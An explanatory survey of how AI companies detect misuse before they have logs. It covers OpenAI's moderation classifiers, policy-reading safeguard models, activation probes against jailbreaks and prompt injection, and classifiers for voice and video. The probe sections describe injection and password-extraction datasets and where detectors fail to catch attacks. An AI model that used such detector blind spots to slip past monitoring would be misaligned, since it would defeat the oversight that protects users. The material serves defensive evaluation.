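Markov and colleagues had trouble finding public data on self-harm or graphic violence, so they had GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, write some. They filled prompt templates with random details to vary the texts. One prompt asked for a forum post about self-harm that used the word "camera" but never the phrase "self-harm". The team then labelled the results and used them to train the first model and give the annotators practice.

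Synthetic text also helped to correct a bias. Early versions of the classifier labelled the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. The team wrote template sentences such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled the gap with either a group of people, which made the sentence hateful, or an object such as a black blanket, which made it safe. The model therefore had to learn that neither a group's name nor an insult is hateful by itself. Adding 69,000 curated synthetic examples raised the AUPRC for hate on OpenAI's production traffic from 0.417 to 0.551, but the AUPRC for graphic violence fell from 0.165 to 0.093.

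Later in the project, the team made the classifier worse by adding unchecked synthetic data. It generated twice as many examples as it had in its labelled training set and counted each one as harmful if the prompt had asked for harmful text. Earlier studies had found such data useful, but they had only a handful of real labels. Markov and colleagues suspect that errors in the synthetic data did more harm in their case because they already had a large, carefully labelled dataset. The company with nine confirmed accounts also has few real labels, so unchecked synthetic examples could still help it at first.

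### Aligning public text with production prompts

The second remedy used production prompts that nobody had labelled. Markov and colleagues trained the model to encode public texts and production prompts in a similar way. The method is called Wasserstein distance guided domain adversarial training, and it has three parts:

- The encoder, f_z, turns a text x into a list of numbers.
- The classifier, f_c, reads those numbers and predicts the categories. Its error on labelled texts is L_c.
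- The critic, f_d, reads the same numbers and returns a single score.

The critic's loss is the gap between its average scores on the two kinds of text:

L_d = | average of f_d(f_z(x)) over public texts − average of f_d(f_z(x)) over production prompts |

The critic tries to make this gap as large as possible, while the encoder tries to make it small without spoiling the classification:

minimise over encoder and classifier: L_c + λ × (maximum of L_d over critics)

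The weight λ sets how much alignment matters compared with classification. Markov and colleagues used 0.01, so reducing the gap by 1 counted as much as reducing the classification loss by 0.01.

Suppose the encoder produced a single number for each text, averaging 2 for public texts and 5 for production prompts. A critic that returned this number unchanged would give a gap of 3, but one that multiplied it by 1,000 would give a gap of 3,000, although the texts would be no further apart. Markov and colleagues prevent this by keeping each of the critic's parameters between −0.01 and 0.01, which limits how quickly its score can change with its input. The largest possible gap then approximates a multiple of the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other.

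In an older version of adversarial training, the critic is a classifier that predicts which dataset a text came from. If the datasets are easy to tell apart, its predictions soon become nearly perfect and small changes to the encoder barely affect them, so training provides little signal for improving the encoder. The Wasserstein version avoids this because its gap still shrinks as the encodings move closer together, and Markov and colleagues found it more stable to train.

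### What alignment gained and lost

OpenAI tested alignment at three stages. The first used about 90,000 public examples, including web text that its annotators had labelled. The second added the 69,000 synthetic examples, and the third added 60,000 labelled production samples. The aligned models also used 100,000 unlabelled production samples. The table gives the AUPRC on production data without and with alignment, averaged over three training runs.

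| Category | Public data only | Plus synthetic | Plus labelled production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 → 0.730 | 0.726 → 0.745 | 0.943 → 0.939 |
| Hate | 0.417 → 0.491 | 0.551 → 0.476 | 0.843 → 0.818 |
| Violence | 0.490 → 0.529 | 0.532 → 0.531 | 0.640 → 0.633 |
| Harassment | 0.258 → 0.369 | 0.326 → 0.356 | 0.453 → 0.482 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 → 0.281 | 0.086 → 0.296 | 0.621 → 0.632 |
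| Sexual content involving minors | 0.592 → 0.759 | 0.779 → 0.777 | 0.911 → 0.936 |
| Threatening hate | 0.393 → 0.643 | 0.570 → 0.577 | 0.851 → 0.854 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 → 0.453 | 0.093 → 0.507 | 0.443 → 0.533 |

With only public data, alignment improved all eight categories, by 0.15 on average. The average gain fell to 0.08 with synthetic data and to 0.02 with labelled production data, where alignment made three categories worse. Production labels helped much more than alignment did. For self-harm, alignment on public data closed about two fifths of the gap between the unaligned public-data model and the model trained with production labels.

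The smaller differences may be due to chance. The validation set had about 5,500 production samples, and a random sample of that size would contain only two to five cases of self-harm. Unless the team deliberately included more, a change from 0.621 to 0.632 means very little.

Adding production labels raised the AUPRC for self-harm from 0.086 to 0.621, a gain that label shift can't explain. Adjusting for a new base rate doesn't change how the model ranks cases, and AUPRC depends on that ranking. The model must have learned something else from the labelled prompts, such as what self-harm looks like in a long prompt or how OpenAI's annotators define it. The labels may also have helped by adding examples of a category that was scarce in the public data.

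Label shift could explain why alignment made the results for hate worse. Perfectly aligned encodings force a classifier to flag the same share of cases in both datasets, which is why its total error has a lower bound when the true shares differ. Hate is common in public abuse datasets, but only 0.17% of random production samples contained it. Self-harm was scarce in both, so alignment would have distorted its results less. The timing also fits, since alignment helped with hate until the team added the synthetic examples, which included the template sentences about hate.

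However, alignment slightly improved the results for threatening hate, which is even rarer in production. The bound also concerns total error, not AUPRC, and with a weight of only 0.01 the encodings were probably far from perfectly aligned. Markov and colleagues suggest more generally that the model failed to find an encoding that worked very well for both kinds of text. That could happen even with equal base rates, because a template sentence and a long prompt may need different features. Reweighting the public data to match production's category rates before aligning would help test the label-shift explanation. If alignment then no longer worsened the results for hate, label shift would be the likely cause.

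### Choosing which prompts to label

The third remedy was active learning, in which the current model helps choose the next prompts for people to label. OpenAI masks personal information in a large random batch of production data, scores the batch with its latest model, and draws from it in three ways:

1. A random sample keeps part of the training data representative of real traffic.
2. A sample of prompts scored above a threshold supplies likely abuse.
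3. A sample of prompts scored close to 0.5 supplies the cases the model is least sure about.

The team then groups the selected prompts by their metadata and weights each group by the square root of its size. A group with 10,000 prompts therefore gets ten times the weight of one with 100, instead of 100 times, so a few large groups can't fill the training set.

Markov and colleagues tested this by starting with 6,000 labelled public examples. In each of three rounds, they scored 500,000 production samples, chose about 2,000 to label, and retrained the model. They also ran the experiment with purely random selection.

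| Category | Share in random selection | Share in active learning | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17 times |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18 times |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 21 times |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 12 times |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 21 times |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10 times |
| Threatening hate | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22 times |
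| Graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17 times |

About 40% of the actively selected samples fell into at least one category, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. The 22-fold increase for threatening hate is imprecise because only two of the roughly 6,000 random samples (0.03%) were in that category. But in every category, active selection increased the share of samples at least tenfold and improved accuracy more than random selection did.

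Active learning works best when there is plenty of traffic to search, and the new assistant has very little. It can also miss abuse that the current model doesn't recognise. If the model gives a malware request a score of 0.01, the request won't be selected as likely abuse or as an uncertain case. Only the random sample could include it, and requests this uncommon would rarely appear there.

The new labels also need checking. If only 0.04% of prompts involve self-harm, an annotator who marks every prompt as safe will agree with a perfect auditor 99.96% of the time. For each category, OpenAI's auditors therefore check 10 samples that annotators marked as harmful and 10 that the model scored above 50%. To find other mistakes, the team splits the training data in half, trains a model on each half and uses it to score the other. The team flags samples where the model disagrees with the label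 and checks some of them. If more than 30% of the checked samples are mislabelled, it has all the flagged samples labelled again.

### When public data began to hurt

Public data gave OpenAI a usable first model, but Markov and colleagues warn that adding academic datasets may hurt once a company has enough good labels of its own. They don't measure this effect separately, but some of the classifier's mistakes show how it can happen. It gave high hate scores to texts containing "#", probably because many of its hateful examples were tweets. It could also classify "all immigrants" as hateful, possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples containing that phrase were hateful. The team responded by changing the mix of public data and adding synthetic counterexamples.

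The finished classifier was limited by its training data. Only about 5% of the samples were not in English, and much of the data reflected an American context, according to the preprint by Markov and colleagues. OpenAI had its customers' consent to train on their prompts, and customers could opt out. To follow the same method, a new company needs permission to read at least some of its users' conversations.

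### OpenAI's later moderation models

OpenAI released a new moderation model built on GPT-4o in September 2024. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) reports that it accepts images as well as text and scored 42% higher than its predecessor on an internal test of 40 languages. It also has two new categories for advice on wrongdoing, such as "how to shoplift", with one of them for violent wrongdoing. The new categories partly address the gap that ToxicChat exposed.

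The data collection methods have changed less. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) still lists production data, active learning, expert labels and targeted synthetic text. It reports an AUPRC of 0.950 for sexual content, but 0.747 for illicit advice and 0.673 for self-harm instructions. The last two categories are more typical of chatbot misuse than of social media abuse, though some of the difference in scores could come from how common each category was in the test data.

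The 2024 model was the first in the series that OpenAI described as calibrated, but its scores will still be too high on a product where abuse is much rarer. OpenAI warns developers that they may need to recalibrate rules based on the scores when it upgrades the model.

### Classifiers that read the policy

All these models learn a policy from examples that people have labelled under it, so changing the policy requires new labels and retraining. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that instead take a written policy as input along with each piece of content. They reason about how the policy applies and return a verdict with an explanation. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends them for new or changing harms, and for developers with too few examples to train a good classifier.

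They are based on Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding it for reaching the same verdicts as human experts. OpenAI often launches a new model with a strict policy, then relaxes the policy as it learns more about how people use the product. In some launches, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of all computing power. For some subjects, such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI reduces this computation by running a small classifier first and sending only the content it selects to Safety Reasoner.

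With this approach, platforms can share policies as well as trained models. OpenAI has published teen-safety policies, written as prompts, on subjects such as dangerous challenges and romantic roleplay. The company with the new assistant could write a policy on phishing and romance scams and apply it from the first day. CoPE, the labelling model trained on contradictory policies, works the same way.

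### How well they follow a policy

In OpenAI's internal test, each text came with several policies, and a model's result counted as correct only if it was right about all of them. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an accuracy of 46.3% for the larger model, 43.6% for the smaller one and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. The general-purpose model GPT-5 scored 43.2% in its reasoning mode. On the public test set from the 2022 paper, both gpt-oss-safeguard models had an F1 of 82.9 using OpenAI's own policies.

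Scores on that test set depend heavily on the policy. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, ran both models on the same texts under the policy of their company, Reflection. Measured against OpenAI's labels, F1 fell to 61.9 for the larger model and 72.0 for the smaller one. After they removed 162 of the 1,680 texts because the original labels conflicted with Reflection's policy, the scores rose to 74.3 and 83.1. Much of the drop was therefore definition shift, and a model that follows a new policy correctly can look inaccurate when tested against old labels.

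Models make errors when they apply long policies with exceptions. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write 1,000 conversations and, for each one, three policies of increasing difficulty. The table shows how often a model identified all the broken rules and no others.

| Model and method | Independent rules | Rules with exceptions and conditions | Rules using invented concepts |
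|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

Each conversation broke about six rules, so this test is much stricter than asking whether it broke any. Checking one rule at a time helped gpt-oss-safeguard greatly on policies with exceptions, partly because the test supplied the context relevant to each rule. But those policies had 29 rules on average, so each conversation needed about 29 checks. One common mistake was to flag a conversation because of a keyword when the chatbot was quoting or rejecting the idea. A company would do better to start with a short policy that has few exceptions.

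A written policy can still be as useful as a set of past decisions. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. On 1,000 random posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.60 with the written policy and 0.59 with the best selection of earlier examples. Using the examples took about three times as long and cost about three times as much. Detailed rules on what counts as a violation roughly halved the share of posts the models flagged. Llama Guard scored only 0.14, compared with 0.44 for the general model it was built from, and giving it the full policy didn't close the gap. Only 27 of the random posts were unsafe, so small differences between models mean little.

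### Trained classifiers still have advantages

OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard. Iris Content Guard, a recent classifier of this kind, learned Reflection's policy from about 60,000 records labelled by a panel of language models and another 107,000 scored by a larger model. It returns a score for each of 14 kinds of harm without writing any text, while the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model wrote an average of 1,758 tokens (pieces of words) per item at its highest reasoning setting.

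Ovalle and colleagues set each model's cut-off so that it flagged at most 5% of safe items.

| Model | Harmful requests caught | Harmful responses caught |
|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 78.6% | 93.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 66.1% | 35.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 62.3% | 31.0% |
| Shieldstral, which reads a policy but doesn't reason | 40.4% | 65.7% |

Reasoning models do badly when they may flag only 5% of safe responses. Their reasoning has usually settled the answer before they give a verdict, so nearly all their scores are close to 0 or 1. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model flagged 10.1% of safe responses by default. Many of these false flags scored as high as the correct ones, so a cut-off strict enough to remove half of the false flags also missed many real violations. The comparison favours Iris Content Guard, since Reflection built both the classifier and the test around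 its own policy. Even a 5% limit is far too loose for the new assistant, where abuse is so rare.

Some newer models that read policies are much faster. *Jev-Guard* (2026) describes one that picks the relevant part of an editable tree of policies and then classifies the content. It takes 240 milliseconds for both steps and classifies 7,033 test cases with 93.72% accuracy. Accuracy alone doesn't show how many false flags it would produce where abuse is rare.

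The new assistant could follow OpenAI's practice and have a policy-reading model check only the sessions its borrowed classifier flags, which would be 80 abusive and 1,998 benign sessions in every 100,000. The Bluesky results suggest that precision would depend heavily on how closely those benign sessions resemble abuse. The figures from Majumdar and colleagues imply that Gemini 3.5 wrongly flagged about 1.5% of the safe posts in the random sample, but about two thirds of the safe posts that Bluesky had already moderated, which were probably borderline cases. If the model performed as it did on the random posts, it would flag 54 of the abusive sessions and 30 of the benign ones, a precision of 64%. If it performed as it did on the moderated posts, it would flag 78 abusive sessions and about 1,330 benign ones, a precision of less than 6%. Staff could find out which estimate is closer by reading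 100 of the sessions that both models flagged.

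## Malicious-prompt detectors tested on unfamiliar data

Running a policy-reading model on every session takes a lot of compute. A probe takes less. It is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a prompt. The assistant computes these anyway, so a probe adds little work. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes did about as well as prompted language models with a fraction of the compute.

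A company with few labels could train a probe on public collections of malicious prompts. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested how such probes perform on a collection left out of their training data. Fomin works for Zenity, a security vendor.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include requests for harmful content, jailbreaks and attempts to extract hidden information such as a password. They also include prompt injections, which are instructions a third party plants in something the model reads, such as an email. Most abuse on the new assistant, such as asking for phishing emails, would count as requests for harmful content.

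The probe is a logistic regression with one learned weight for each activation. For Llama-3.1-8B, it uses 4,096 activations from the end of the user's message.

In ordinary cross-validation, researchers shuffle all the prompts and split them into five parts, so every part contains prompts from every dataset. They train on four parts and test on the fifth. Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains on all the datasets except one, tests on that one, and repeats this for each dataset. Fomin merged one small dataset into a very similar one, which left 17 rounds.

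| Model | AUC, ordinary cross-validation | AUC, dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the gap calculated from the rounded figures for the smallest model is 16.9. For Llama, AUC falls from 0.996 to 0.912, so a random benign prompt outscores a random malicious one in 8.8% of pairs instead of 0.4%.

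The held-out AUC may exaggerate the problem a little. Many of the datasets contain only one class, so Fomin had to pool the scores from all 17 rounds to calculate the AUC. Each round trains a different probe, and a probe that scores everything slightly lower than the others would reduce the pooled AUC even if it ranked its own dataset well. But AUCs within single datasets also varied widely, from 0.655 to 0.994.

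Six datasets came with an official test set. For each, the next table compares Llama's accuracy on that test set after training on the same dataset with its accuracy when the whole dataset was held out from training. The two columns use somewhat different samples.

| Dataset | Familiar | Held out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks and injections) | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
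| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks and role-play) | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron (business emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset (instruction overrides) | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard (context manipulation) | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

Results for the other datasets were just as uneven. The probe caught 91% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 43% of those in HarmBench. It wrongly flagged 0.4% of the ordinary instructions in Dolly and 17.4% of the Enron emails. Results also depended on the language model. On InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool responses, the probe caught 99% with Llama-3.1-8B and none with the smallest Qwen model.

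### How the dataset gives away the label

Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious examples, and five contain only benign ones. Every Mosscap prompt is malicious and begins with the same instruction to guard a secret password, while Enron consists entirely of benign business emails. A probe could therefore learn to label a prompt malicious because it contains the password instruction, or benign because it contains an email header.

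Both rules work perfectly on Mosscap and Enron in ordinary cross-validation, because the test prompts come from the same datasets as the training prompts. When Mosscap is held out of training, the probe has little chance to learn the first rule. The second rule would cause errors on LLMail, a dataset of emails that all contain injected instructions.

The activations do contain information about which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin trained another classifier to identify the dataset, and it was right 89.1% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. Its accuracy rose to 96.6% when it used features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many separate features that are easier to interpret.

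To find out which features act as shortcuts, Fomin defined a retention score. It compares a feature's weight in the full probe, w, with its weight when dataset i is missing, w₋ᵢ, and keeps the lowest ratio:

retention = minimum over all datasets i of (w₋ᵢ / w)

Take two invented features and three datasets:

| Feature | Full weight | Without Mosscap | Without LLMail | Without SafeGuard | Retention |
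|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the model to play a character | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Mentions a password | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.1 |

Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By that standard, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama (28%) and 22 of 50 on Gemma (44%) were shortcuts. These shares depend heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, the share is 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with a cut-off of 0.7.

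A low score also doesn't prove that a feature is spurious, because the score measures dependence on a single dataset. Mentioning a password may be a real sign of password extraction, and its weight may drop sharply only because no other large dataset contains that kind of attack.

The shortcuts don't fully explain the gap either. Removing all 14 from the Llama probe changed its average AUC on datasets containing both classes by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for them. Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points across five datasets that contain both classes, where recognising the dataset doesn't reveal the label. Some of that drop may be definition shift, since each dataset's makers used their own definition of malicious.

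### Fixes that didn't close the gap

Fomin tried several standard remedies, with limited tuning. The table shows how each changed average accuracy on held-out datasets.

| Remedy | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training, so that the datasets look alike | +0.4 |
| Subspace projection, which removes the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Reweighting prompts by the size of their dataset | −0.5 to −1.0 |
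| Reweighting by type of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing the two classes | −0.1 to 0 |
| Deleting the shortcut features (Gemma only) | +0.7 |

Adversarial training was unlikely to work here, because aligning sources forces errors when their base rates differ, and the base rates here range from 0% to 100%. The projection result is more informative. Removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing, while removing the 16 that identify the dataset raised accuracy on LLMail by 21 points and lowered it on InjecAgent by 34. Some of the information that identifies a dataset evidently also helps to identify attacks, so removing it can lower accuracy.

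Changing the training data may work better. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) sharply reduced false alarms in agent sessions by adding harmless training examples that matched the attacks in position and format.

### Comparison with other detectors

Fomin also tested downloadable detectors, including Meta's Prompt Guard 2, Llama Guard 3, and Llama-3.1-8B itself, prompted to act as a judge. For each comparison, Fomin set the probe's cut-off so that its false-positive rate on benign datasets matched the detector's. The probe's training data excluded the dataset being tested. The table shows the share of attacks caught.

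| Detector | False-positive rate | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Injections in documents | Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100% |
| Probe | 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 11.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% |
| Probe | 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 54.1% |
| Llama as judge | 4.4% | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% | 31.8% |
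| Probe | 4.4% | 67.0% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 63.4% |

According to the paper's introduction, the probe outperforms all three other detectors on indirect attacks at matched false-positive rates. But in the paper's figures, Prompt Guard 2 is well ahead on injections in documents, and the strict 0.4% setting is closest to what a new product needs. For the assistant, Llama Guard's 97% on harmful requests matters more than the probe's lead on injections. However, the other detectors may have been trained on some of these datasets, which would inflate their scores.

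Two detectors built specifically for prompt injection did badly in opposite ways. ProtectAI's detector flagged 4.2% of benign prompts but caught none of the harmful requests, though it wasn't built to find them. Deepset's detector caught nearly everything but also flagged 82% of benign prompts.

### Probes trained on only two datasets

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, found an even larger failure. It used seven language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and trained each probe on one malicious and one benign dataset, with at most 500 prompts from each. Accuracy on new prompts from the same two datasets was always above 98%.

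They then tested the probes on three unfamiliar datasets. The probes caught 0.4% to 43% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 0% to 31% of those in HarmBench, so accuracy fell by 56 to 99 points. On Dolly's benign instructions, it fell by only 4 to 21 points. The probes mostly classified unfamiliar prompts as benign.

Wang and colleagues concluded that the probes had learned wording and sentence patterns instead of harmfulness. They supported this with four further tests:

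- A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases did nearly as well on familiar data, usually exceeding 95% accuracy.
- They had GPT-4o make malicious prompts harmless while keeping their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these prompts.
- When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions to change their structure as well, the probes correctly passed 83% to 100%.
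- On harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process, the false-positive rate was 40% to 80%.

There is strong evidence that these probes relied on surface patterns, but this may reflect the training data more than a weakness of probes in general. If every malicious example is a short harmful question and every benign one comes from a set of ordinary instructions, training does not push a probe to separate topic from style.

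Broader training seems to help. On the same Llama model, Fomin's probe caught 91% of AdvBench prompts and 43% of HarmBench prompts, compared with at most 42% and 29% for Wang and colleagues. Some of that advantage came from training on similar data, because each dataset stayed in training while the other was held out. When Fomin held out both, accuracy on them fell from 71% to 45%. A company whose abuse resembles none of its training sources can expect accuracy closer to 45%.

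When Wang and colleagues asked three of the language models themselves to classify the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts, the models got at least 96.5% right, although they may have seen these public datasets in training. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, used this ability by adding a short instruction to classify the message and reading the activations after it. This raised the average AUC across nine held-out datasets containing attacks by nearly 4 points on Llama, 3 on Gemma and less than 1 on Qwen. Asking for a meaningless label, A or B, worked about as well. The follow-up shares an author with the original study, and David and Fomin don't claim that their method closes the gap.

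### Independent tests and counter-evidence

*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) found similar failures when it tested detectors on unfamiliar datasets, using 12 combinations of training and test datasets. A trained classifier wrongly flagged 47% of benign prompts on average and missed 17% of malicious ones. A method that compared prompts with typical examples of each class wrongly flagged 33% of benign prompts but missed 26% of malicious ones.

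In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested 15 released detectors at a false-positive rate of 1%. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, which imitates the records an AI agent reads. PIGuard's published training data included 1,116 full BIPIA inputs. It also included 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack texts, but only as short prompts. When Liu placed the attacks inside database records, having trained on their text gave PIGuard no advantage. It caught 52% of the attacks it had trained on and 56% of the others.

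*PIDS-Bench* (2026) found that changing only a prompt's format mainly increased false alarms on benign inputs. This matters for the assistant because its users paste in contracts and code. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) compared several kinds of detector on three unfamiliar test sets and found that the best one changed from set to set.

Some studies report much better results. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) held out one family of attacks at a time and reported an average recall of 99.98% with no false positives. In *BASIS* (2026), probes trained on one type of injection also worked on five others. But both studies drew their benign prompts for training and testing from the same source, so they tested the detectors on new attacks without the unfamiliar benign prompts that a new product would also bring.

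*SelfGuard* (2026) did change the benign data, and its detector's AUC fell only from 0.977 to 0.972. This is counter-evidence, but the detector is for prompts with images, and the test had 218 benign examples.

### What held-out testing can tell a new product

Each held-out dataset stands in for a newly launched product that has no labels. The company could run the same test before launch by treating cases from its messaging platform as one more dataset. The spread of results would be more useful than the average. On the assistant's 10,000 sessions, a false-positive rate of 0.4%, as on Dolly, would mean about 40 false alarms, while a rate of 17.4%, as on the Enron emails, would mean about 1,740. With differences this large, the company also couldn't estimate the base rate from the number of flags.

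The cut-off is also hard to carry over. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) set cut-offs to give a 5% false-positive rate on Dolly, then applied them to real chatbot traffic. A linear probe's false-positive rate rose to 12–20% on ToxicChat and 15–26% on WildChat, another collection of real conversations.

A new product can partly solve this without labels. If only one session in 1,000 is abusive, its unlabelled traffic is almost entirely benign, so a cut-off that flags 1% of all sessions has a false-positive rate between 0.9% and 1.0%. The drawback is lower recall. At a 1% limit set on real traffic, Tehabsim and colleagues' linear probes caught an average of 19% to 42% of attacks, despite average AUCs of 0.88 to 0.95. If the assistant's abusive sessions were equally hard to detect, its staff would read 100 flagged sessions out of every 10,000 and find two to four of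 the ten abusive ones.

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three released detectors on several kinds of attack without changing their cut-offs. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the kind, and gave the missed attacks an average probability of 1% or less of being malicious. Reviewers who were sent only borderline scores would therefore catch almost none of the missed attacks.

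Held-out testing also doesn't measure how common abuse will be. Nearly half of Fomin's prompts were malicious, so attacks count far more toward the reported accuracies than they would on the assistant. The datasets mostly contain single prompts, while the company has to judge whole sessions and accounts. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026), a vendor's evaluation, uses leave-one-dataset-out testing as one of several diagnostics and applies a single cut-off to all 16 of its benchmarks. The single cut-off is closer to real use, since a new product can't tune its cut-off for each kind of abuse in advance.

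Fixed datasets also don't capture how some users will react to being blocked. Fomin warns that a small gap between familiar and held-out data doesn't guarantee safety against people who adapt, and Liu treats measured detection rates as upper limits for the same reason. False-positive rates don't depend on attackers. In Liu's tests, the detectors with the most false alarms on one agent benchmark also tended to have the most on the other, while their ranking by attacks caught was much less consistent. A company choosing among detectors can therefore be more confident before launch in ruling out those with too many false alarms than in picking the one that will catch the most abuse.

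## Agents and other new AI products: detection before there are logs

AI companies face this choice whenever they launch a product in a new form, such as a voice mode, a video generator or an agent that operates a web browser. They may have millions of conversations from earlier products but none from the new one. OpenAI has documented several such launches in its system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards. It usually began with its existing classifiers and added new ones for what those couldn't detect.

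### Voice: reading a transcript

When OpenAI gave ChatGPT a voice mode based on GPT-4o in 2024, it kept its text moderation classifier. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), software transcribes both sides of the conversation, the classifier reads the transcripts, and the system blocks the output if it finds certain kinds of serious content.

The card's comparison of safety in text and speech measures how well the model refuses, not how well the classifier works. OpenAI had a synthetic voice read out its written safety tests. The model avoided unsafe answers in 95% of the written tests and 93% of the spoken ones. OpenAI notes that such tests may miss the effects of intonation, background noise and people talking over each other. All three could also cause errors in a transcript.

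Even a perfect transcript leaves out how the words sounded. Kath and colleagues note that "Sorry, I cannot do it for you" can be neutral or abusive depending on the tone. In a study they describe, a classifier that used both sound and text correctly classified 92% of short conversations, compared with 86% and 88% for two that used only text.

A transcript also doesn't show whose voice the model is using. In rare cases during testing, GPT-4o unintentionally imitated the user's voice. OpenAI built a new classifier that compares the model's voice with the approved ones. In internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation, with a precision of 96% in English and 95% in other languages. OpenAI also needed a new filter to detect music.

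A classifier's flag rate can differ sharply between text and voice conversations. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) applied classifiers for emotional use, rather than misuse, to 398,707 conversations. Most of the classifiers fired 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. The paper attributes this to differences in how people use the two modes. That is plausible, but the classifiers may also score transcribed speech differently, and flag rates alone can't rule that out.

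The same ambiguity would be serious for an abuse classifier. If the new assistant's flag rate tripled in voice mode, the company would have to listen to some of the flagged conversations to learn whether abuse or false alarms had increased.

### Video: frames, descriptions and sound

Older classifiers can check video once software has converted it into still images and text. The first version of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, built on safety work for ChatGPT and the image generator DALL·E, according to OpenAI's *Sora System Card*. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) lists DALL·E and GPT-4o's image generator among the sources of Sora 2's safeguards. Sora 2 runs classifiers on the prompt, frames from the finished video, a written description of the scene and a transcript of the sound. A reasoning model trained on OpenAI's content policies also checks the finished video.

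OpenAI tested the system on thousands of prompts from red teaming, in which people try to produce forbidden results. Depending on the category, it blocked 95.1% to 99.7% of unsafe videos and let through 94.6% to 99.1% of harmless ones. These figures cover the whole system, so they don't measure how well the older classifiers transferred.

Recall was highest for self-harm, where the system caught 99.7% of unsafe videos and wrongly blocked 5.4% of harmless ones. At that rate, nearly all blocks would be mistakes where abuse is rare, but ordinary videos of pets and birthdays are probably much easier to judge than those in the test.

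OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* explains that the company also tightened its policies relative to image generation because Sora's output is more realistic and includes motion and sound. This is an example of definition shift, since a scene that reviewers had allowed as a still image might break the rules as a video. Some of the old labels could therefore be wrong for the new product.

Some misuse isn't visible in a video's frames. A classifier may recognise a face, but the frames don't show whether the person agreed to appear. At launch, OpenAI therefore blocked videos of real people unless they had opted in through a feature for sharing their likeness. It also acknowledges that classifiers can't easily detect some deceptive videos because the deception depends on context, and it uses watermarks and metadata to show where a video came from.

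OpenAI has kept adding to this system instead of replacing it. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes image and text classifiers that date back to GPT-4o's image generator, along with a reasoning model that checks both the request and the finished image.

### Agents: reading the screen and the actions

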